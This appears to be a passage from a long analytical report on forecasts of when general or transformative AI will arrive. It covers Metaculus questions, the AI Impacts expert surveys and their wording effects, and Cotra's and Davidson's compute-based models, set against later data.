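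Both dates passed with the Metaculus question still open. One missed median is weak evidence, and a second on the same question adds little, because much the same people were making the same guess.

During 2025 the forecast for general AI moved about two and a half years later. Kokotajlo's median moved by about the same amount over a similar period, so the change wasn't unique to Metaculus. Most of the change was reversed in the weeks between the June and July 2026 snapshots, when the median for general AI moved more than two years earlier and the median for weakly general AI moved almost ten months earlier. These reversals came around the time that Amodei says AI progress sped up sharply. They may also reflect who happened to update, because Metaculus gives new forecasts a lot of weight.

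The median forecasts for general AI made in early 2025 and July 2026 are only months apart, but the spread around them narrowed. *Forecasting AGI*, a blog post that compared prediction sites in early 2025, recorded lower and upper quartiles of December 2026 and March 2039. By July 2026 they were March 2028 and October 2036. Forecasters had become more confident that general AI would arrive neither very soon nor very late.

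### What the three-year gap shows

The two July medians are three years and two months apart. They come from the same website on the same day, and probably from many of the same people, so most of the usual reasons for forecasts to differ don't apply. The gap is therefore good evidence that changing the tests alone can move a forecast by years.

The robotics test probably accounts for much of the gap between the two forecasts. *Forecasting AGI* reported that in early 2025 AI was furthest from passing the robotics and programming tests, but was improving much faster at programming.

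The gap between the forecasts for the easier and harder tests varies over time. In June 2026 it was about four years and eight months. It then shrank by a year and a half, to about three years, in the following weeks, although nobody had changed either set of tests. The gap also depends on which part of the forecast is compared.

| Point in the July 2026 forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
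|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance | 23 September 2026 | 26 March 2028 | 1.5 years |
| 50% chance | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 years |
| 75% chance | 1 November 2029 | October 2036 | About 7 years |

These numbers could mean that if AI advances quickly, it will pass the harder tests soon after the easier ones, and if it advances slowly, robotics could take many more years. The table can't confirm this because Metaculus combines the forecasts for each milestone separately, so the table doesn't show how many years any one forecaster expects between the two.

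The two groups of forecasters also overlap only partly, and they do not update their forecasts together. Between the June and July snapshots, users added 65 comments to the question on weakly general AI and 16 to the one on general AI. Someone impressed by a new model might revise one forecast and forget the other, which would change the gap between the two forecasts even if that person's views about robots stayed the same.

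In a third question, Metaculus forecasters estimate how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In July 2026, the median among 357 forecasters was 28 months. Adding this to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Adding medians this way isn't strictly valid, and the 357 are a smaller and perhaps different group from those who answered the other two questions. Still, it would be strange to expect an AI far beyond human ability to arrive before one that can pass a programming test and build a model car. Either the forecasts are inconsistent, or many forecasters expect something other than intelligence to delay general AI, such as robotic hardware or the testing itself.

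### Problems with the tests

Both questions ask when someone will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system. A company could have an AI able to pass every test but no reason to prove it. Playing *Montezuma's Revenge* would do little to promote a product that writes software, and few customers need a model car assembled. To pass the Turing tests, a company might have to undo some of its AI's training, since developers train chatbots to admit that they are AI and to refuse certain requests. A judge could identify most chatbots by making a request that they are trained to refuse.

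A forecaster who expects general AI in 2028 might enter 2030 to allow for a delay in testing. The rules for general AI reduce this problem by also accepting a credible statement from the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Forecasters must then guess how readily developers would make such a statement and how strict the panel would be.

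Some of the tests are outdated. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019. AI can pass several of the written tests, so the date depends on whichever test remains. Forecasters have disagreed about which test AI will pass last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four for weakly general AI, because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. A trader in the Manifold market on weak AGI bet against its arrival by the end of 2025 because of the video game test and the requirement for a unified system.

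Small details in the rules can also matter a lot. Some copies of the criteria for weakly general AI require that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than that, and outsiders would struggle to check. *Forecasting AGI* raised the possibility that the APPS problems contain errors. If more than a tenth of the answers were marked wrongly, even a perfect programmer would score below the required 90%. Similarly, a bad answer key in just one of the knowledge test's 57 subjects could keep a system below the 75% required in each.

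If a source that a question relies on no longer exists, Metaculus administrators try to find an equivalent, and they may annul the question if they can't. Metaculus doesn't score annulled questions, so forecasters have no incentive to account for the chance of annulment. The published dates therefore apply, in effect, only if Metaculus finds a way to resolve the question under its rules.

Other critics think the tests are too easy. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous*, an online comment on the weakly general AI question, suggested that someone could take an existing language model and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would count as unified, because one network would do everything, but it might be no better than before at anything else. Seven traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong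 AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that eventually passes the general AI tests will not deserve to be called general AI. That market is tiny, and its creator decides the result by personal judgment.

Delays in testing would make the published dates later than the arrival of the abilities people care about, while narrow training on the tests would make them earlier. These effects can't be assumed to cancel out, because nobody knows how much either one affects the medians, or how many forecasters have read the rules closely enough to consider either effect. Someone who read only the title of the general AI question, for example, could easily miss the robotics requirement.

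### How accurate Metaculus has been

Metaculus has a good record on ordinary questions. Its combined forecast did better than 99.5% of entrants in a 2023 prediction contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and better than 97.7% in 2024. Metaculus also reports that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But most such questions resolve within about a year, which lets forecasters learn from their mistakes, and they have not yet had that feedback on when general AI will arrive.

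Metaculus has a limited track record on dates in AI. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions about when something would happen in AI, seven of which had resolved. Six of those seven events came before the median forecast date, and five of the six came before the 25th-percentile date. This sample favors early events, because questions about later ones are still open, so it can't show on its own that forecasters tend to predict dates that are too late. To correct for this, the analysis looked at how many of the 41 questions forecasters had expected to resolve by then. They had given four questions a 25% to 50% chance, and one of the four resolved, which is about what a well-calibrated crowd should expect. With so few cases, the record gives little reason to shift the dates in either direction.

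### Comparison with powerful AI

Anthropic's "early 2027" is a date for powerful AI, while the Metaculus median of November 2030 is for general AI, so the gap of almost four years is not necessarily a disagreement. General AI requires much less intellect than powerful AI, and a single demonstration is enough. But the system must also assemble a model car, so either milestone could come first.

The forecast for weakly general AI is more useful for judging Anthropic's date. Powerful AI should be able to pass all four of the easier tests, so it is unlikely to arrive much before a system that can. The July forecast gave weakly general AI a 25% chance by September 2026 and 50% by September 2027, which suggests roughly 40% by the end of April 2027. Anyone who accepted that forecast should have given powerful AI less than a 40% chance by then, and probably far less, because the 75th percentile of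 SAT students is far below a Nobel Prize winner. This conflicts with the "we expect" on Anthropic's website. The 40% limit is only approximate, though, because some of the remaining 60% or so may come from doubts about testing.

Manifold's definition of AGI has no robotics requirement, only that the AI "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". *Forecasting AGI* reported that in early 2025, traders gave this a 47% chance before 2028 and 57% before 2029, which puts the median in early to mid-2028. The Metaculus median for general AI was about two years later at the time. This gap is consistent with the idea that robotics delays general AI, but the two sites also have different forecasters, and Manifold's looser wording leaves more room for argument about whether AGI has arrived.

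Some markets forecast an announcement of AGI rather than its arrival. At the same time, Polymarket gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2025, and Kalshi, another real-money market, gave 24%. Manifold gave a 14% chance that AGI would actually arrive that year. *Forecasting AGI* suggested that OpenAI might make such an announcement as marketing, so a high price in these markets was weak evidence of technical progress.

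Metaculus has also asked forecasters about the world five years after AGI. In July 2026 the median forecast for world economic growth was 7.4% a year, from 35 forecasters. The median forecast for the share of the US population in work was about 40%, from 28 forecasters, compared with around 60% now. Such a fall in employment would enormously change how people live, but growth of 7.4% is only two or three times the recent rate. Some forecasters use a tenfold acceleration in growth as the standard for transformative AI. By that standard, the Metaculus forecasters expect transformative AI to arrive at least five years after AGI.

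## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has collected AI researchers' forecasts since 2016. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI produced the widely quoted date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the same month, it also produced a date of 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), although the two milestones are nearly the same.

### How the survey works

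AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose address it could find, about 20,000 researchers. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods (2025) cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, but notes that only about 10% could be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

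The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants $50. AI Impacts keeps the survey to about 15 minutes by giving most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

Each of them supplied three points on a probability curve. Half named the number of years until they would give the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the probability of the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to these points and then averaged were gamma distributions, which are lopsided, start at the present and have a long tail into the future. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the probabilities that N respondents give to arrival by year t, the combined forecast is

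F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the published median is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher is sure that HLMI will arrive by 2047 and another is sure that it won't. Their combined forecast is 50% by 2047, which neither of them believes.

### Results since 2016

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
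| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The HLMI date hardly moved in six years, then fell by 13 years in just over a year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The longer invitation list probably didn't cause the drop, because researchers from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

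Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry and writing a good high school history essay. On average, the date for a 50% chance moved one year earlier, though for 11 tasks it moved later. Most of the tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates could not have moved 13 years closer. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their view of when human-level AI would arrive more than their view of what AI would do next.

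*Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, included some respondents from the 2016 round. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Researchers new to the survey held similar views to the 2016 respondents. The 2019 results are hard to compare with the others in the table because, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions.

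Respondents in 2023 thought AI was unlikely to far surpass humans soon after reaching HLMI. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence only 28 months after weakly general AI, which is a much easier milestone to reach than HLMI.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the expected dates have moved earlier again. If so, 2047 is too late as a summary of what AI researchers believe. The 2024 answers were also about two years old when they were published. The 2023 round is still the one with a journal paper and an independent reanalysis, so it gives the best evidence of how the questions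 affect the answers.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and at lower cost than people. For both, it tells respondents to ignore adoption.

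An occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, decides whether to operate, makes incisions and talks to families. Choosing what to do next and coordinating the work are tasks too. A machine that did all of these better and more cheaply would do the surgeon's job better and more cheaply. So if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, and HLMI cannot arrive before FAOL. FAOL might arrive first, because people do many things that nobody pays them for and because its definition requires only that the machines "could be built".

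The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. Yet the researchers gave later dates for FAOL than for HLMI at every level of probability. The 20% and 80% dates in the next table come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data.

| Chance of arrival | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
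|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 |

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions. With 1,714 people in one group and 774 in the other, chance could not have put so many more skeptics in the second group. All three rounds with published figures also show a difference of 60 years or more. The questions must have caused it, and because the second milestone is no harder than the first, the difference is mainly an effect of wording.

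"Wording" here has to include everything that came with each question. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they list several possible reasons.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, but this can't explain much of the difference by itself. The HLMI group gave about a 50% chance by 2051 on that assumption, while the FAOL group gave 20% without it. For the assumption to account for the difference, researchers would have to think there is at least a 60% chance of a major disruption to science before mid-century.

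The FAOL group also had more preparation. Before the main question, they gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could take over, so they already had a hard case in mind. The HLMI group had no such prompt and may have thought about typical tasks, even though the question said "every". If this is the main cause of the gap, the later date is the more considered one. But the hard cases people chose don't inspire much confidence, because the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and AI has since advanced especially fast in both.

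Respondents may also have misread the FAOL question. Some may have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to, or have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If so, the two groups had different milestones in mind, though not the ones in the definitions.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is closer to the survey's forecast for HLMI (24 years) than for FAOL (93 years). Most respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers, which would make 19 years an overestimate. But human-level performance in a single area is an easier milestone than HLMI, and the median respondent had worked in their area for only five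 years.

Sarma and colleagues also attribute the gap to wording, but a long gap would be reasonable under their looser definition of HLMI. The 69-year gap is surprising only because this survey's questions set almost the same standard.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey also randomly asked some respondents to name a year and others to name a probability, and the expected wait for HLMI was twice as long in one group as in the other. The table compares all four versions of the question, using the median answer to each in 2023 before any curve-fitting.

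| | Asked for the year of a 50% chance | Asked for the probability by a given year |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years away (2043) | 50% within 40 years (2063) |
| FAOL | 70 years away (2093) | 10% within 50 years (2073) |

Someone who saw only the top left answer would conclude that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2043, while someone who saw only the bottom right would conclude that they think this very unlikely in the next half century. Both answers came from randomly chosen members of the same profession, who responded in the same month.

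The effect also appears in narrower questions, such as Adamczewski's example of a retail salesperson's job. Researchers asked to give a probability for 2043 had a median answer of 50%, but about 85% of those asked to name the year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier.

Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. The numbers in the question may influence the answers, because someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take them as a hint about the normal range, which would make 10 years seem early. Metaculus avoids part of this problem by having forecasters draw a whole curve, which they can inspect and correct. The surveyed researchers entered only numbers and never saw the curves that Grace and colleagues later fitted to their answers.

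### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski's main change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and pool the answers. The pooled answers give a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. A good argument for pooling is that Grace and colleagues already combine answers that name a year with answers that name a probability, because these differ only in wording. If the questions about tasks and occupations also differ only in wording, their answers should be pooled too. Adamczewski also found that the HLMI date had received far more publicity than the FAOL date, so most people who have heard of the survey know only the earlier date.

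Pooling doesn't resolve the contradiction, however. The truth need not lie between two inconsistent answers, and if some of the FAOL group were thinking about adoption, their answers don't belong in a forecast of feasibility. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement.

In the reanalysis, Adamczewski also combined the individual forecasts by taking the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. A minority with high probabilities for early years can raise the mean a lot but has little effect on the median. Using the median usually makes the early part of the combined forecast later and the late part earlier. The 20% date for HLMI moved from 2031 in the original analysis to 2048 in the pooled version, and this choice accounts for some of those 17 years. The difference matters to anyone who wants to prepare for an early arrival.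 Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was the better choice.

A few enormous answers leave the simplest summary, an average of the dates themselves, too distorted to be useful. Among respondents asked for a number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000.

The shape of the curves mattered least. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points exactly. Grace and colleagues chose the curve that minimized the squared errors in probability, which sometimes fit two points well and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski used flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed.

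### How much researchers disagree

The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but a quarter of the respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski recommends publishing this range with the pooled forecast, and giving two dates, such as 2048 and 2103, instead of a single median.

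Respondents disagree so much about FAOL that the combined forecast resembles hardly any individual's. In the fitted curves, the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 fall into two large clusters, one close to zero and the other close to certainty. The published median of 2116 is roughly where the two clusters balance. A substantial minority of the curves remain well short of certainty even for 2500, which is why the combined forecast doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

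Opinion on HLMI is less polarized but still varies widely. Among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance, about 15% chose 2030 or earlier and about 15% chose 2073 or later. So in 2023 a sizable minority of published AI researchers already had timelines similar to those of Amodei or the Metaculus forecasters, even though HLMI is in some ways a harder milestone.

Researchers don't seem to realize how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

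### Objections to the survey

Critics object that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to forecast it. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical things that affect progress. The answers also contain contradictions besides the one about occupations. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, three years longer than they expected it to take for machines to be able to do every task. AI solved such a problem about three years after the survey. AI Impacts concedes that the answers vary so widely that most individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate, but argues that the group as a whole could still be right.

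Respondents also answered quickly. In 15 minutes, each had to estimate dates for several tasks and for human-level AI, as well as the chance of human extinction, and few would have had time to build an argument for any of these answers. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which improves the questions but doesn't give respondents more time. Its main defense of the survey is that governments already have to act on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated ones. It advises treating the results as rough estimates that call for more careful study, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with the attention that a date like 2047 receives.

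Self-selection has drawn the most criticism, mainly because the survey asked about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI hadn't opened the invitation.

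AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that its sample was skewed toward people concerned about AI risk. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else.

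These replies are convincing about risk but less informative about dates. The best evidence on dates comes from comparing groups that responded at different rates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others. Without this bias, the survey would have given a slightly earlier date, by less than two years.

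Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may also overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, because optimists are more likely to enter it. Higher response rates can't correct for this selection. But it would have to be extraordinarily strong to affect forecasts as much as question wording does, since asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the date by 69 years.

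### Newer evidence

The 2047 date comes from answers researchers gave in October 2023, but readers can easily mistake it for a more recent forecast. Grace and colleagues released a preprint in January 2024, and the journal version appeared in October 2025, prompting new coverage such as PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The headline's "could arrive by" also makes the median sound like an early possibility.

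Apart from the 2024 round, surveys of AI researchers published in 2026 add little about dates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. A researcher could favor a slowdown even if HLMI were thirty years away, though the respondents may have become more worried because they now expect powerful systems sooner. More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the panel's members with skilled forecasters and the public.

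## Models that forecast transformative AI from computing power

Some forecasters estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, project how fast the available computing power will grow, and calculate when there will be enough. Every step is explicit, so readers can later check which assumptions were wrong. This is hard to do with surveys, because respondents rarely show their reasoning. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median date of 2052. Later data showed that its forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly good, but its forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low.

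### What transformative AI means in these models

Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and Cotra expressed this as a rate of economic growth. The world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Another tenfold acceleration, from today's 2% or 3%, would mean growth of 20% to 30% a year. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

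Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so software could qualify because of the growth it would cause, even if slow adoption kept actual growth low. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky preferred a definition based on ability. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

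Cotra's model estimates something narrower than either definition, the year when a developer could afford the computing power to train one model that would be transformative if copied and used everywhere. Cotra told Filan that transformative AI might come sooner than this, if a collection of specialized programs had the same effect, or later, if developers had the computing power but lacked suitable training data. Rose Hadshar, who compared the model with tournament forecasts, likewise describes its output as the probability that the required computing power is attainable by a given year. The 2052 date is therefore when the training run becomes affordable, and an economic boom would have to come after it.

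### The calculation

The amount of effective compute available for one training run in year *t* is

E(t) = S(t) × H(t) × A(t)

where S is the money a developer is willing to spend, H is the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys, and A is the saving from better algorithms. If algorithms improve so that the same result takes half as many operations, A doubles.

Let R be the number of operations needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of the starting year. The forecast is then

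P(affordable by year t) = P(R ≤ E(t))

If effective compute starts at E₀ and multiplies by *g* every year, it reaches the requirement R in log(R/E₀) / log(g) years. Suppose a developer has 10^27 operations of effective compute today and that this grows tenfold a year. A requirement of 10^30 operations would be met in three years, and one of 10^35, which is 100,000 times larger, would be met only five years later.

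Since nobody knows the requirement, a forecaster spreads probability over many possible values. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Operations required | Chance | Running total | Wait if compute grows 10-fold a year | Wait if compute grows 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 10% | 10% | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 10^30 | 20% | 30% | 3 years | 5.4 years |
| 10^32 | 25% | 55% | 5 years | 9.0 years |
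| 10^35 | 25% | 80% | 8 years | 14.4 years |
| 10^38 | 10% | 90% | 11 years | 19.8 years |
| More | 10% | 100% | Longer | Longer |

The running total passes 50% at a requirement of 10^32, so the median wait is five years with fast growth and nine with slow growth. Changing the growth rate changes every wait in the table by the same proportion, so the growth rate matters as much as the requirement, which is much less well understood.

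### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used biology to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would require, because the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence. The main estimate had four steps.

1. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires about once a second. If each firing does the work of 1 to 10 arithmetic operations, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second.
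2. A transformative model might not need every human ability. But engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's, as cameras are compared with eyes. Cotra judged that the second effect was larger and assumed a model that uses 10^16 operations a second, ten times as many as the brain.
3. Going by the neural networks of the time, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
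4. Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples rises with the parameter count to the power of about 0.8.

The training requirement is then the number of operations per second, times the number of examples, times the length of each example in seconds of the model's experience. Cotra called this length the "effective horizon length". A model learning to write a plausible sentence gets feedback on every word, but one learning a new profession might have to practice for months before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. At 10^16 operations per second, 22 trillion examples of 32 seconds each would require about 7 × 10^30 operations. Cotra's median was about 10^31 operations for short horizons and 10^38 for the longest.

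Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, so she treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses. She added three hypotheses based on other ways of estimating the required computing power, and gave all six a probability.

| Anchor | Assumption about the requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computing as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
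| Short horizon | Brain-like network, with examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Amount of training data depends on the size of the human genome | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, with examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all animal brains did over evolutionary history | 10% |
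| None of these | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

The evolution anchor is the total computation performed over the history of animals with nervous systems. Cotra put it at roughly 10^41 operations, based on an estimate that all the animals alive at one time together performed about 3 × 10^24 operations a second. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it needed more computation than that total.

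Cotra ruled out training requirements below 10^23 operations, because developers had already used that much computing to train a model. She also reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27, because some company would probably have built transformative AI already if so little computing were enough. The largest remaining estimate was still about 10^22 times the smallest.

Cotra combined these requirements with her forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms, and estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Open Philanthropy cared less about the median than about whether there was a real chance within 10 to 20 years, because that would justify spending more on AI risk immediately. The model gave about a 15% chance by 2036, which was high enough to justify the spending.

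### How the inputs compared with reality

In 2025 John Crox checked the growth rates in Cotra's model, and in a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections for the next few years. The figures below come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which discusses Crox's results. The expected figure for training compute follows from the other two.

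| Yearly growth | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, so they anticipated much of the data center boom. They left out the growing length of training runs, which explains some of the gap between forecast and actual computing power. But algorithms account for about three quarters of the total error, measured on the logarithmic scale that determines how long the wait for transformative AI will be.

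At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute increases about 140,000-fold in five years. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the same increase takes just over nine years. By 2025, AI developers therefore had roughly as much effective compute as the model's inputs implied for 2029, and the gap was still growing.

The estimate for algorithms came mainly from one paper, in which Hernandez and Brown measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress toward transformative AI because researchers could not practice on that task directly, so she lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years. Without her adjustment, the estimated rate of progress would have been 68% a year instead of about 30%, still far below the actual 200%. Astral Codex Ten attributes the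 rest of the gap to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by then and left few improvements to find, while researchers working on the most advanced models still had many.

Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part of the model she had spent the least time on. But the model used a single growth rate for them instead of a range, so the final probabilities didn't reflect this doubt. A range would have given early dates a higher probability from the start. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out the problem two years later and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster.

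The calculation that produced 2052 depended on an input now known to be wrong, so the date is useful mainly as history. Transformative AI could still arrive in 2052 or later, because the world economy is growing far more slowly than 20% a year and might not reach that rate for decades, even if AI becomes very capable.

### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and raised its chance of arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was a change in the milestone. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research work would be enough, because the faster progress that followed would soon produce AI that could do the rest.

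The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. Programming offers quick feedback and plenty of existing code to learn from, so a model might transform AI research without learning to master new skills from scratch. Cotra also expected investment and automation to accelerate progress, and she corrected her starting point, because a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as many operations as she had assumed. At 3.6-fold growth a year, a tenfold correction brings the date forward by just under two years.

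Cotra's forecast moved from 2052 to 2040 partly because her new forecast was for an easier event, so the change does not only reflect greater optimism about technology.

Her statements in 2026 are mostly about that easier event. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research that year, and thought this much more likely within three to five years. In November, Cotra (2026) discussed a METR report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but had no part in the investigation. METR found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

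Cotra used the components of effective compute to work out how much AI must be helping.

1. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so better algorithms had to account for the whole acceleration. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. With Epoch AI's growth rates of 3.6 for computing and 3.0 for algorithms, the figure is about 3.2.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, output rises with the square root of labor. A speedup of two to three times therefore requires four to nine times as much labor.
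3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra estimated that AI must now be multiplying researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelve.

Cotra wrote that if this acceleration is self-reinforcing, a "naive extrapolation" points to superintelligence within a year, though she did not present that as her median. Outsiders have little to check it against, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, Cotra, who wrote the best-known forecast for the 2050s, now takes seriously the possibility of superintelligence in 2027.

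### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's 2020 model treated progress in hardware and algorithms as trends that would continue regardless of what AI could do. In 2023 Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, replaced the trends with a feedback loop. In his model, as AI becomes more useful, companies invest more in it, and AI does a growing share of the research into better chips and algorithms. Both effects increase effective compute, which makes AI even more useful. Davidson focused mainly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of people's cognitive work to doing all of it.

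According to Astral Codex Ten, adding the feedback loop brought the median for AGI forward from 2053 to 2043. Crox then ran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030. Correcting the inputs therefore moved the date more than adding the loop did, even though the loop was the model's main innovation. The two changes also reinforce each other, because AI starts helping with research sooner when growth is faster.

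The loop was only a prediction when Davidson built the model, but METR's report has since provided some evidence about it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates three links and compares each with what he had expected.

- Better AI leads to more research labor. This was much stronger than Davidson had thought.
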